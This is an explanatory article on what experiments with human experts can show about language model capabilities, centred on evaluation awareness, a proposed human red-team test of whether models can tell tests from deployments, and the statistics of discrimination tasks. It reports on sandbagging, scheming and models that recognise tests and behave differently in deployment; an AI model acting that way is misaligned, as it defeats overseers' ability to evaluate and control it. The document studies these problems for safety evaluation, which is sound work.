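# What experiments with human experts can show about the capabilities of language models

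## The inference from people to models

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Current models also write software, search the web and operate other programs. The companies that build them, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, usually test a model by setting it a task and scoring the result. For some tasks, this method is dangerous or its results are hard to trust, so some researchers have proposed setting the task to skilled people instead and using their results to infer what a model could do.

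When human experts fail at a task, their failure can be evidence that a language model would fail too. Similarly, if a dozen professional mathematicians fail to solve a problem in an hour, a teacher can be fairly sure that a class of schoolchildren would fail, without testing the children. She could be wrong if one of the children had seen the solution the week before, or if the mathematicians had to work without paper. Inferences from people to language models usually go wrong for similar reasons, either because the model has an advantage that the people lack or because the people worked under a handicap that the model does not share.

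Experiments of this kind come with a small vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination task | The participant must say which of two sources or situations an item came from | Sorting essays into those by students and those by a model |
| Deception detection | A discrimination task in which the two classes are truthful and deceptive statements | Watching a filmed alibi and judging whether the speaker is lying |
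| Expert | A person whose training or work gives them unusual skill or experience at a kind of task | An engineer who breaks into clients' networks for a living, at their request |
| Capability | What a person or model could do on a task under favourable conditions | The best time a runner could manage, rested and on a flat track |
| Performance | What a person or model did on one occasion under given conditions | The same runner's time last Sunday, in the rain |
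| Accuracy | The share of correct answers; with two equally common classes, guessing gives 50% | 60 right out of 100 is 60% |
| AUC | The probability that a randomly chosen item of one class scores above one of the other; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | A judge who finds every lie more suspicious than every truth has an AUC of 1 |
| Upper bound | A level that the model supposedly does not exceed, inferred from what people failed to do | Experts could only guess, so the model could only guess |
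| Lower bound | A level that the model supposedly at least reaches, inferred from what people managed to do | People reached 70%, so the model would reach at least 70% |
| Disanalogy | A difference between the human's task or abilities and the model's that may change the result | The people could take notes and the model could not |

"Expert" is the least precise of these terms. A customs officer who has questioned travellers for twenty years is an expert by occupation, but only a test can show whether she is any better than a layperson at spotting liars.

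AUC ("area under the curve") is the share of lie-truth pairs in which the lie gets the higher suspicion rating, with ties counted as half. Suppose a judge rates six statements for suspicion on a scale from 1 to 10. The three lies get 9, 6 and 4, and the three truths get 7, 3 and 2. The lie has the higher rating in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Accuracy also depends on the rating above which the judge calls a statement a lie. If she calls everything above 5 a lie, she gets four of the six right (67%); if she calls everything above 3 a lie, she gets five right (83%). The AUC is the same in both cases because her ratings are the same.

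### Why researchers would test people

One reason to test people in place of models is that testing models can be dangerous. Charlie Griffin, of the control team at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. At one extreme, a developer releases the system and watches what happens, which is very informative but may be catastrophic. At the other, the developer relies on safe substitutes, comparable to experiments in a petri dish, which may not measure what matters. Tests with trusted people fall between these extremes, because an employer can let them work in a real computing environment where it would not yet trust a new model.

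The model may also not try. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, calls deliberate underperformance on a capability test "sandbagging". A low score from a model that might sandbag has at least two explanations, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this objection to a developer's risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, which used capability tests to argue that the model lacked the skill to evade monitoring. Redwood judged the evidence fairly weak, because the model plausibly often recognised the tests as tests and might have held back on purpose, and because the testers had plausibly not drawn out its full ability. People can hold back too, but an experimenter can pay them for correct answers and ask them afterwards what they did.

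Developers want their tests ready before the next model arrives, so sometimes they have no model to test. A test that fools current models may not fool a stronger one. Human experts are available now, and if the inference is sound, their result applies to every model up to their level, including models not yet trained.

### A safe test and a dangerous deployment

All three reasons apply to evaluation awareness, the case for which researchers have worked out the inference most fully. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses the term for a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use (deployment). Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) also includes adapting behaviour accordingly. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it covers only the discrimination task, not what the model does with the answer.

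The ability to recognise a test matters because safety policies often require precautions or limits on release if a model shows dangerous capabilities on set tests, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* notes. A model that recognises the test could pass it and behave differently later. According to OpenAI, awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

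A natural remedy is to make tests more realistic. Griffin and his co-authors argue that realism runs into a limit, which they call the safe-to-dangerous shift. An alignment evaluation has to be safe, so the tester restricts the harm that the model could do if it misbehaved. A useful deployment has to give the model some power to affect the world, and with it some power to do harm. The two situations therefore differ in a way that better stage-setting cannot remove. (The authors mostly treat "safe" and "dangerous" as a pair of opposites and concede that in practice there are degrees.)

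The same difference makes it hard to measure evaluation awareness directly. A discrimination task needs examples of both tests and real deployments, but the developer is not yet willing to risk deploying the model. An experimenter could see whether the model distinguishes imitation deployments from ordinary tests, but both are tests. A model that labelled every item "test" would be right each time, yet it would score 50% against the experimenter's labels, the same as chance. The experimenter would find no evaluation awareness in a model that might easily recognise a real deployment. Methods that go beyond behaviour, such as examining the model's internal states or written reasoning, have the same problem, because researchers have to check them against data from real deployments before relying on them.

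One reader of the work suggested solving the problem by showing that the imitation pair is *easier* to tell apart than the real pair. A model that failed on the imitation pair would then fail on the real one as well. Griffin agreed that one could argue this way, but said it postpones the problem, since the experimenter would still need to know how hard the real pair is. He thought it challenging to build an imitation pair that captures the differences that matter.

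### The human-team proposal

Griffin and his co-authors published their own partial answer on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI and rationality, between the end of April and early July 2026. They propose replacing the untrusted model in the experiment with a human red team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Here the team has the narrower job of working in a series of computing environments and saying whether each is a test or a deployment.

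The experimenters build two kinds of environment. The imitation evaluation stays close to the evaluation that the model will later face, with changes where a human could not otherwise work in it. The imitation deployment is also staged, but it is dangerous in the same way as a real deployment because team members can use coding tools, submit jobs to a computing cluster and access the internet. The experimenters can allow this because the participants are people they trust. The team also has help from language models, including a classifier trained on records of the team's sessions.

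If the team cannot tell the two kinds of environment apart, the authors take this as evidence, by analogy, that models of about expert level could not tell real evaluations from real deployments. If the team succeeds, the evaluation's designers have a fault to fix, and they can repeat the exercise on the new version. The authors prefer an upper bound to a best guess, partly because they think designers can safely keep adjusting an evaluation against a robust bound. They also think a safety argument is easier to make from a cautious figure than from a point estimate.

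Their comparison of the available methods shows what they are paying for.

| Who does the sorting | What the result is worth | Danger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier that sees only the opening prompt | Weak evidence | None | Cheap |
| A weaker model, already released, that explores the environment | Stronger evidence | Slight | Quite cheap |
| A human red team | An upper bound | Safe | Expensive |
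| The untrusted model itself, in real deployment | The true answer | Greatest | Quite cheap |

The two cheap and fairly safe methods can expose an obviously unrealistic evaluation, and the authors would use them before paying people. A good result from either method is only weak evidence that an evaluation is realistic, because the classifier has little information to use and the authors do not expect released models to try very hard to work out whether they are being evaluated. A reader asked why the models could not be instructed to try. Griffin answered that they could, but he distrusts instructions for drawing out ability on tasks unlike those in a model's training, so the resulting figure would be looser.

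The post proposes a design but reports no trial of it. It limits what a trial could prove to models of roughly expert level, meaning models that do not exceed human experts on certain tasks whose results are hard to verify. It argues that this range includes all the models developers need to work out safe controls for more powerful ones. For models far beyond human ability, it predicts no such bound without substantial progress on the hard parts of alignment.

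A successful trial would not rule out scheming either, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to behave well. The bound covers one route to scheming, and the paper notes that there may be others. It adds that any argument from incapability assumes a coherent agent, one that acts on steady aims and waits for an opportunity. A model better described as playing a succession of characters might behave badly in deployment without having worked out that it was deployed. When asked how strong the overall case was, Griffin was "somewhat optimistic" that the human exercise, together with a separate test of how well models plan, could give a reasonably strong argument against intentional scheming. He thought this would improve on the current state of the art but fall short of assurance.

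### The argument in premises

Stripped of its setting, the proposal is an argument with three premises.

1. The people are at least as capable at this kind of task as the model.
2. The people's task is analogous enough to the model's task.
3. The people failed at their task.

Therefore the model would fail at its task.

It helps to write the argument as a chain of comparisons, in which each term stands for a capability:

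> model at its own task ≤ people at the model's task ≤ people at their own task ≈ chance

Premise 1 supplies the first step of the chain and premise 2 the second. Premise 2 requires only that the people's task be no harder than the model's, so the tasks can differ in other ways. Giving the people extra help does not weaken an argument from their failure, because they failed even with that help.

The right-hand end of the chain is less secure than premise 3 makes it look, because experimenters observe a team's performance, while the chain depends on its capability. A team may fail because the task is impossible, or because it had too little time and poor instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when red teams identify no risks, this does not imply that the risks are low, since faults often escape detection, especially when the team has limited access or resources.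 What a team finds can also depend on its members, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and whether the model has tools. So premise 3 has to mean that the people failed under conditions good enough to show what they could do, with enough trials to tell a real failure from bad luck.

Premise 1 is less secure than it looks for a model "of expert level", because nobody performs at a single level across all tasks. The proposal notes that language models have long surpassed people at some tasks, such as predicting the next word of a text. A model could match a good engineer at engineering and still be better than her at telling two sources apart. The proposal splits the discrimination task into searching for evidence and weighing what the search finds, and it argues for the human side of the comparison separately in each part. Its main gap, by its own account, is that a model's unusual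 skill at weighing evidence might also guide its search, and it reports no strong evidence either way.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses attempts to find the limit of a model's ability by training it to do its best on a task. One reason it gives that these attempts may fail is that a model might do better with some inhuman strategy than by imitating human demonstrations. If this can happen when the model itself is studied, it can certainly happen when people are studied in its place. A team's failure shows that the methods people thought of do not work. To conclude that a model would also fail, one needs a reason to believe that it has no better method, and a general ranking of the model below the team is weak evidence of that.

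### The argument in reverse

Reasoning from people to models can also start from human success. If people can do a task, a model at least as capable as they are could do it too. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations*, an essay on the limits of testing, applies this to AI evaluation through a thought experiment in which a competent person takes the AI's place. The person has their own goals and knows that an evaluation may come. If such a person could defeat the evaluation, the essay argues, it works on AI now only because AI is not yet capable enough to do the same.

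The essay goes through cases of rising difficulty. An examiner can find out whether a translator knows French, because the translator has no reason to hide it. A manager learns something from reviewing an employee's work, though less if the employee understands how the review works. Employers have no reliable test of whether somebody will steal, so they rely on audits and divided duties. According to the essay, societies hardly try to test whether a person can be trusted with great power, and build constitutions and term limits instead. The evidence is general knowledge about institutions, without measured success rates, so the argument gives no figure for any particular model. The essay claims only a lower bound on how hard evaluation is, and it gives no date by which AI will reach the human level.

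In measured form the reverse argument has its own chain:

> what people did ≤ what people could do at their task ≤ what they could do at the model's task ≤ what the model could do

The argument from people's success has a firmer starting point than the argument from their failure. Unless the result was luck, succeeding at a task proves that a person can do it, whereas failing doesn't prove that they can't. The other two premises are reversed. The model must now be at least as capable as the people, rather than no more capable, and the people's task must be no easier than the model's, rather than no harder. A difference between the two situations can therefore invalidate one argument without harming the other. If the people had an assistant that the model will lack, for example, their failure is stronger evidence that the model will fail, but their success is weaker evidence that it will succeed.

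The essay lists several differences between people and AI models. Testers can inspect a model's internals, repeat a test without the model remembering it, and control what it knows about its situation more tightly than they could with a person. Each of these could keep a present-day model from doing what a person of similar ability would do. But a model might also pay attention to things that people overlook, which weakens any upper limit on its abilities inferred from human failure.

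Using an experiment with people to draw conclusions about a model requires other evidence of how the model's ability compares with theirs. If sixty people fail at a discrimination task, that is evidence that a model no better than they are at the task would also fail, and if they succeed, it is evidence that a model no worse would also succeed. Before anyone has tested a model, we usually don't know how it compares with people, and without that comparison the human score sets no bound on the model's ability.

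## What success and failure at telling two things apart can prove

Even without a comparison to a model, an experiment with people can show that two sources differ. If people sort items from the two sources better than chance, the sources differ in a way that an observer can detect, and others might detect it too. If people do no better than chance, the sources may be identical, or they may differ in a way that these people missed. Success therefore proves more than failure, and statistics can quantify how much more.

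### The best possible score

Suppose two offices send out letters. Every letter closes in one of three ways, and the offices use the three in different proportions.

| Closing | Office A | Office B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Regards" | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| "Best wishes" | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| "Thanks" | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The total variation distance (TV) between the two offices is half the sum of the differences, which is 0.20. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) gives an equivalent definition of TV as the largest gap between the probabilities of the same event under the two sources. "Regards" has a gap of 20 percentage points, and no other closing or combination of closings has a larger one. TV is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same item.

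A reader who has to name the office from the closing alone does best by picking the office that uses that closing more often. She answers A for "Regards" and B for "Thanks", and it makes no difference what she answers for "Best wishes". If she says A there, she gets 80% of office A's letters right and 40% of office B's, which averages 60%. No rule does better. For any two equally common classes,

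> best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

Any rule for telling A from B answers "A" for some set of items. Its accuracy on A's items is the probability that A produces something in that set, and its accuracy on B's items is 1 minus the probability that B does. The two accuracies therefore add up to 1 plus the gap between those probabilities, and by definition that gap cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV). *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fact in the form of Le Cam's lemma, by which the two error rates always add up to at least 1 − TV. A detector reaches this limit if it always chooses the source under which the item is more probable.

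The formula also works backwards. An observer whose true accuracy is *a* proves that

> TV ≥ 2*a* − 1

An accuracy of 60% proves a TV of at least 0.20, and 75% proves at least 0.50. These bounds hold however the observer tells the two things apart, even if she can't explain how. An experiment only estimates her true accuracy, so a careful researcher puts the lower end of the confidence interval into the formula.

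An observer's accuracy doesn't give an upper bound on the total variation distance (TV) between two sources. Accuracy of 50% proves only that TV is at least 0, which is true of any two sources. The sources may be identical, or a better observer might be able to tell them apart every time.

Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, report an experiment that compared 44 fingerprint examiners with 44 untrained people of similar age, gender and education. Each examiner and the matched novice judged the same 24 pairs of prints from real case files, which the experimenters had chosen because they were very hard to tell apart. The novices were right 58.8% of the time, which is better than chance, and the examiners 82.7%. Adding each group's accuracy on matching and non-matching prints and subtracting 1 gives a lower bound on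 TV of about 0.18 for the novices and about 0.65 for the examiners. A researcher who had tested only novices could not have known how much information the prints contained.

Michel and Näf point out that reducing an item to a single score can lower the TV but never raise it. The same is true of showing an observer only part of the item. So if people succeed with a partial view, the complete items must differ at least as much, but failure doesn't rule out that they could have identified the source from the rest of the item.

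### Skill and leaning

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of skill when an observer favours one answer. Robson and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1% of the population. A doctor who tells every patient they are healthy is right 99% of the time but has no ability to diagnose the disease. If the two classes are the same size, always giving the same answer scores only 50%, but a milder bias can still lower a skilled observer's score.

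Signal detection theory separates an observer's skill at telling two classes apart from her bias towards one answer. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* describes the standard version, in which every item gives the observer an impression of a certain strength. The strengths for each class follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. The sensitivity, d′ ("dee-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the strength above which the observer answers "signal", measured from the midpoint between the curves. A positive *c* means that she is reluctant to say "signal".

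An experimenter can calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of signals the observer reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of non-signals she reports as signals). The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

> d′ = *z*(H) − *z*(F)
>
> *c* = −½ × [*z*(H) + *z*(F)]

An observer with no bias toward either answer has an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of *z* and turns a position back into a proportion. A d′ of 1 then gives 69%. If the same observer becomes cautious and adopts a criterion of 1, she reports 31% of the signals and 7% of the non-signals, and her accuracy falls to 62%. With a criterion of 2, it falls to 53%. She still perceives the difference as well as before but rarely reports a signal, so a researcher who looked only at her accuracy might conclude that she was guessing.

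In the fingerprint experiment, "same finger" counts as the signal. Treating each group as a single observer gives a d′ of about 1.9 for the examiners and about 0.5 for the novices. The examiners were reluctant to declare a match (*c* of about 0.2), while the novices declared matches too readily (about −0.3), including for more than half of the prints that came from different fingers.

### Adding up weak evidence

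An observer who gets 54% right, roughly what people average when they judge whether somebody is lying, is barely better than a coin. If she has no leaning, her d′ is about 0.20. Now suppose somebody hands her 100 items, tells her that they all come from the same source, and asks her to name it once at the end. She can add up her 100 impressions. The distance between the centres of the two curves becomes 100 times as large, but the random variation becomes only ten times as large, because accidental highs and lows partly cancel. Her d′ for the whole batch is therefore about 2. For *k* independent items,

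> d′ for the batch = √*k* × d′ for one item

| Items from one source | d′ for the batch | Accuracy in naming the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 62% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 400 | 4.0 | 98% |

The observer has to carry the evidence from each item to the next, which not everyone can do. She also has to keep track of how strong each impression was. If she writes down only "A" or "B" for each item and goes with the majority after 100 items, she is right about 79% of the time instead of 84%.

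The rule depends heavily on the reader's errors being independent. Letters from one office may share a typist, so whatever misleads her in one letter misleads her in the others. If her errors had a correlation of only 0.1, she would reach 62% accuracy with 100 letters and would stay below 63% however many more she read.

Pooling texts settled part of a dispute about whether machine-written text can be detected. Some researchers had argued that detection becomes impossible as the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing shrinks, because even the best detector has an AUC of only about 0.6 when the TV is 0.1. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that this limit applies to a single text. The TV between batches of texts rises towards 1 as the batches grow, unless the two sources are identical. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated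 Text Detection* (2023), a claim that detection is possible or impossible needs more context, including how much text the detector gets.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. When they gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUC rose from 73% to 97%. The bell-curve model predicts a rise to only about 81% for two independent texts, so the √*k* rule explains just part of the gain. Existing detectors from other developers improved from around 50% to around 90% as the passages grew longer.

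### Rare signs

So far, every item has carried a little evidence. When the evidence is concentrated in a few items instead, average accuracy is a very poor guide to what an observer could do.

Suppose that office A makes a particular misprint in 1% of its letters and office B never does, and that the letters are otherwise the same. The TV is 0.01, so nobody can name the office correctly more than 50.5% of the time, and the best possible AUC is 0.505. But a reader who knows about the misprint can be certain that any letter containing it came from office A. If she may decline to answer when she sees no misprint, she is never wrong. Her score is low only because the experimenter makes her guess on all the other letters.

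Pooling helps much more here than when the evidence is spread thinly over all the items. A second pair of offices might also have a TV of 0.01, but with a very slight difference in every letter, as in the bell-curve model. A reader would then need a batch of about 17,000 letters to name its source with 95% accuracy, compared with about 230 for the pair with the misprint. The slight, even difference fits a rule from Chakraborty and colleagues, in which the number of items needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV quadruples the number. Michel and Näf prove that when one source mixes a few distinctive items into otherwise ordinary output, the difference can be detected with a number of items that grows roughly with 1/TV.

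An experiment can easily miss a sign like this, because the sign may never come up. The chance that 100 letters from office A contain no misprint is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. A 95% chance of at least one misprint requires about 300 letters from office A, or about 600 altogether if half come from office B. Even then, a participant sees perhaps three misprints. She may not notice them, and if she does, three certain answers hardly change her score.

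Michel and Näf simulated a case of this kind. One source produced ordinary points, and the other mixed such points with 1% from a different region. They trained a classifier to tell the sources apart and tested it on 10,000 points from each. Under the usual rule, the classifier named whichever source it rated more probable. It was right 49.9% of the time, and the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this good if the sources did not differ, was 0.65. They then had it name the mixed source only when it rated that source above 70%. It did so for 75 points from the mixed source and 13 from the ordinary one, and the p-value fell to 0.0009, although overall accuracy was still only 50.3%. With the same points and classifier, they detected the difference only when they looked at the confident cases.

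This is a good reason for experiments with people to record how sure participants are and to let them say they cannot tell. Robson and colleagues recommend keeping "inconclusive" answers separate from forced choices.

### How much a chance result rules out

Even for the observer who took part, a score of 50% is only an estimate of skill. The fewer the trials, the more skill that observer could plausibly have and still score 50%.

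| Trials | 95% confidence interval around 50% | d′ at the upper end | What that d′ would give on 100 independent items from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 0.50 | 99% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 0.25 | 89% |
| 2,000 | 48% to 52% | 0.11 | 71% |

An observer who scores exactly 50% over 100 trials could still have a true accuracy close to 60%, which is enough to identify the source of a large batch almost every time. If the score is still 50% after 2,000 trials, the true accuracy is probably much closer to 50%, but it could still be slightly higher. An experimenter needs about 960 trials to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an observer with 54% accuracy from one who is guessing, using the usual 5% significance threshold.

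These figures assume that the trials are independent. Two thousand judgments by 20 people give a less precise estimate than 2,000 independent trials would if the people differ in skill or all judged the same few items. A result that is "not significantly different from chance" doesn't show that the participants lack skill, because a small experiment is likely to produce that result even if they have some. To draw a conclusion from failure, a researcher should first decide how much skill would matter and then run enough trials for the interval to exclude it.

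### Game-theory problems by professors and by GPT-5

*Human or Machine?* (Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi, 2026) tests most of this in an experiment on people with relevant training. The experiment examined whether these people can tell exam problems written by professors from problems written by GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The problems covered undergraduate game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices.

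They collected about 150 problems from courses at five American universities and had GPT-5 write more than 100 with each of two prompts. The short prompt was the kind of request an instructor might make. In the long one, which was 277 lines, they told GPT-5 that an expert evaluator would try to identify its work and that it should avoid detection. A second model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote solutions for all the problems and reworded every problem in one uniform style, so that evaluators would have to judge by content. The final collection had 90 problems by professors and 90 from each prompt.

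The evaluators were 35 doctoral students in economics and 32 undergraduates who had taken a game-theory course. Each judged 40 problems, drawn at random from an equal mix of human and machine work, and earned a fixed fee plus 50 cents for every correct answer. They received no feedback while judging. One group saw long-prompt problems with solutions, another short-prompt problems with solutions, and a third long-prompt problems without solutions.

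The evaluators were right 50.9% of the time on average. The doctoral students scored 49.9% and the undergraduates 52.0%. The best evaluator got 70% and the worst 30%, about the range that 67 people would produce by tossing coins. The scores had a standard deviation of 8.2 points, close to the 7.9 expected from guessing, so there is little sign that a few of the evaluators were skilled.

A bias toward answering "human" does not explain the low score either. Evaluators had this bias, so they recognised 56.9% of the professors' problems but only 45.0% of GPT-5's. These rates give a d′ of about 0.05 and, with "machine" as the signal, a criterion of about 0.15. Without the bias, the same d′ would still give only 51% correct.

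Forty judgments are too few to show much about any one person. An evaluator needs 26 correct answers out of 40 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and somebody with a true accuracy of 54% reaches that score only about one time in nine. Golub and colleagues therefore pooled all 2,680 judgments. They shuffled the labels "human" and "machine" among the problems 10,000 times and recalculated the accuracy of the same answers each time. Fewer than 2% of the shuffles gave an accuracy as high as the true labels did (p = 0.014). They concluded that the evaluators had collectively detected a difference that could not be seen in individual results.

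That p-value is probably too low. Each evaluator saw about equal numbers of both kinds of problem, so meaningless labels should agree with the answers 50% of the time. The published average over the shuffles is 48.8%, probably because the professors' problems with solutions were used in two of the three groups. The article's appendix counts 450 problems, which fits the design if a problem counts separately with and without its solution. Professors would then have written 180 of them and GPT-5 the other 270. The evaluators answered "human" 56% of the time, so labels shuffled in those proportions would agree with them 0.56 × 0.40 + 0.44 × 0.60 of the time, which is 48.8%. Against a 50% baseline, the pooled score is unremarkable, since guessers would do at least as well in about 18% of such experiments.

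The evidence about solutions needs the same correction. Evaluators were right 51.2% of the time when they saw solutions and 50.3% when they did not. Among answers given with medium or high confidence, the figures were 53.4% and 50.0%. Golub and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0006 for the 53.4% (their conclusion gives 0.012) and infer that the difference between human and machine problems lies in what the solutions require. However, the two groups combined in that figure have p-values of 0.072 and 0.086 when analysed separately, and against a baseline of 50% the combined p-value would be about 0.02. Chance could also easily produce the gap between 53.4% and 50.0%, and in the paper's regression over all the answers, seeing solutions had almost no effect on accuracy. Solutions may have helped evaluators who felt fairly sure, but the experiment is too small to establish this.

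A classifier provides much better evidence that the two sources differ. Golub and colleagues measured nine simple features of each problem, such as its length, the number of equations and the number of sub-parts, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which source the problem came from. On problems held out from the fitting, it was right 70.0% of the time for the long prompt and 66.7% for the short one. The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the problem. Professors' solutions had 2.27 words for every word of the problem, compared with 1.96 for the short prompt and 1.66 for the long one.

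By the formula TV ≥ 2*a* − 1, these scores put the TV at about 0.40 for the long prompt and 0.33 for the short one. With only 180 problems in each comparison, a cautious reader would lower these to about 0.27 and 0.20, which is still a substantial difference. Trained and paid evaluators had looked at the same problems and found almost none of it. Anyone who had taken their 51% as a ceiling on what was possible would have been wrong by almost 20 percentage points, and the method that proved them wrong was a regression on nine counts and ratios. (The regression had labelled examples to learn from and the evaluators did not. Golub and colleagues also expect that different prompts could easily remove these particular clues.)

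The article suggests that no student or colleague could recognise even a complete exam as machine-written, because evaluators did no better than chance over 40 problems. But each evaluator's 40 problems came from both sources, so nobody judged a batch from one source. For an evaluator with a d′ of 0.05, the suggestion is about right, since 40 independent problems from one source would raise her accuracy only to 56%. The classifier's 70% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05, and ten independent problems from one source would raise it to 95%. Problems by one author tend to resemble each other, so its accuracy on a real exam would probably be lower.

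## Capability, performance and comparable test conditions

The evaluators who could not pick out GPT-5's exam problems had no labelled examples to learn from, unlike the regression that outperformed them. An hour of practice might have taught them to compare the length of a solution with the length of its problem, or it might not have helped. Their score of 51% measures their performance under those conditions. Any inference from the evaluators to a model depends on the evaluators' capability, which a score can overstate or understate.

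Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate both errors with students. One passes a test by cheating, and another knows the subject but fails out of nerves. Machines can also score higher than their abilities warrant. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, trained an image-recognition network to classify drawings by whether they contained a closed outline among loose lines. The network got 99.95% right and people got 88.4%, though the figures are not strictly comparable because people chose between two drawings, which is easier than judging one. When the experimenters changed the colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, whereas people still scored 90.5% with white lines in place of black.

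Funke and colleagues then trained a second network that could use only patches of each drawing that were too small to trace a whole outline from. It was still close to 90% accurate. All the loose lines had long edges, so a line that stopped after a short edge could only belong to an open outline. The experimenters had designed the task with human vision in mind and left in a clue that people do not need. People who search a test environment for signs that it is a test could likewise overlook clues that a model might notice.

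### Firestone's three remedies

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied an old distinction from linguistics, between performance and competence, to results like these. Competence here means much the same as capability. Firestone argued that people and machines can score differently without differing in competence, because experimenters tested them differently or because they differ in something else, such as memory capacity. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues, 2021) restates one of his examples. If training on a biased collection of photographs rewards a network for attending to surface texture, the network will rely on texture more than people do, but this doesn't show that such networks in general see differently from people.

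Firestone proposed that experimenters limit machines like humans, limit humans like machines, and fit the task to each "species". Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) take these three remedies as their starting point in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. To limit a machine, experimenters might give it pictures with no more detail than an eye takes in at a glance. Cowley and colleagues limited people when they tested how well people learn a new category from one example. Their participants sorted computer-generated objects that resembled nothing in everyday life, because the program in the comparison lacked a lifetime of experience with objects such as cups and shoes.

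Fitting a task to both humans and models can mean giving them different items. Funke and colleagues re-examined a study in which photographs were cropped and blurred until most people could no longer name the object. People's success rate fell by 0.71 on average between the smallest recognisable crop and the next one down. Computer vision programs' success rate fell by only 0.14 on the same crops, and the original researchers concluded that human vision uses features that the programs lack. But the crops marked the limit of what people could recognise, which was not the programs' limit. When Funke and colleagues used a similar procedure to find a network's own limit, the network's confidence in the right answer fell by 0.99 at the last step.

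Lonnqvist and colleagues point out that even when test conditions are fair, researchers often have not settled which human results a network would have to reproduce. Some people do not fall for certain visual illusions, so a network that isn't fooled by them may still see as people do. This problem mostly doesn't arise in discrimination tasks, because each item has a known source.

### A fair comparison can set a false ceiling

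Firestone's remedies suit a researcher who wants to know whether people and machines share an ability. A researcher who wants an upper bound has to let people perform at their best, because the argument from human failure requires that they fail even then. Restricting people to make the comparison fairer therefore weakens the bound.

Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, show how much test conditions can change a result. They tested image classifiers rather than language models, but the design problem is the same. They used photographs of household objects at odd angles and in odd places, such as a plate on a bed. In most conditions, people saw each photograph for 50 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask. In that time, signals in the human visual system probably travel in only one direction, as they do in the conventional networks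 that Kul and Wills tested. The most accurate model was a version of CoCa available in June 2024, which had learned from images paired with text.

The results below are for photographs with their backgrounds intact, all from the same set.

| People's viewing time | People's task | People's accuracy | CoCa's task | CoCa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | Choose from nine names | 86% | Choose from nine categories | 92% |
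| 50 ms | Type any one word | 71% | Choose from 1,000 categories | 70% |
| No limit | Type any one word | 94% | Choose from 1,000 categories | 70% |

CoCa wins in the first row, draws in the second and loses by 24 points in the third. Statistics alone would not have shown that the result could reverse. The data favour a real difference over none by more than 1,000 to 1 in the first row, where CoCa wins, and by more than a trillion to 1 in the third, where it loses.

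Kul and Wills interpret the drop between the first two rows as a sign that human vision is more flexible, because people lost 15 points and CoCa lost 22. This is plausible, but the test changed differently for each: people went from choosing among nine names to using any word they liked, while CoCa went from nine categories to 1,000. Kul and Wills suggest that future experiments give people the list of 1,000.

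Kul and Wills ran the group with no time limit to find out the most that people could do. That group scored 23 points higher than the 71% from the brief glimpses, so the 71% is not an upper bound for people, and there is even less reason to treat it as one for models. An argument from people's success can still use the 71% as a cautious lower bound, because people who can name that many of the objects after 50 milliseconds could name at least as many after a longer look.

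### Why failure is weak evidence

Researchers know that a good score can mislead. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) complain that language model researchers rarely apply the same caution to bad scores, although psychologists routinely do so with human subjects. They suspect the reason is a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism, which means crediting models with human qualities on too little evidence. The result is the opposite fault, anthropocentric bias, in which researchers hold models to human standards without justifying those standards. Their article, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, describes two forms of the bias.

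The first form is "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a model must lack an ability if it fails a test of it. Something else may have caused the failure. A child who speaks two languages may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way, and a student who cannot solve a problem in her head may solve it on paper.

How much this matters depends on how often a capable model would fail. Suppose that a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model without the ability would fail the test 95% of the time.

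| | Capable model fails 10% of the time | Capable model fails 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable, after a failure | 10% | 39% |
| Chance that the model is capable, after a success | 95% | 89% |

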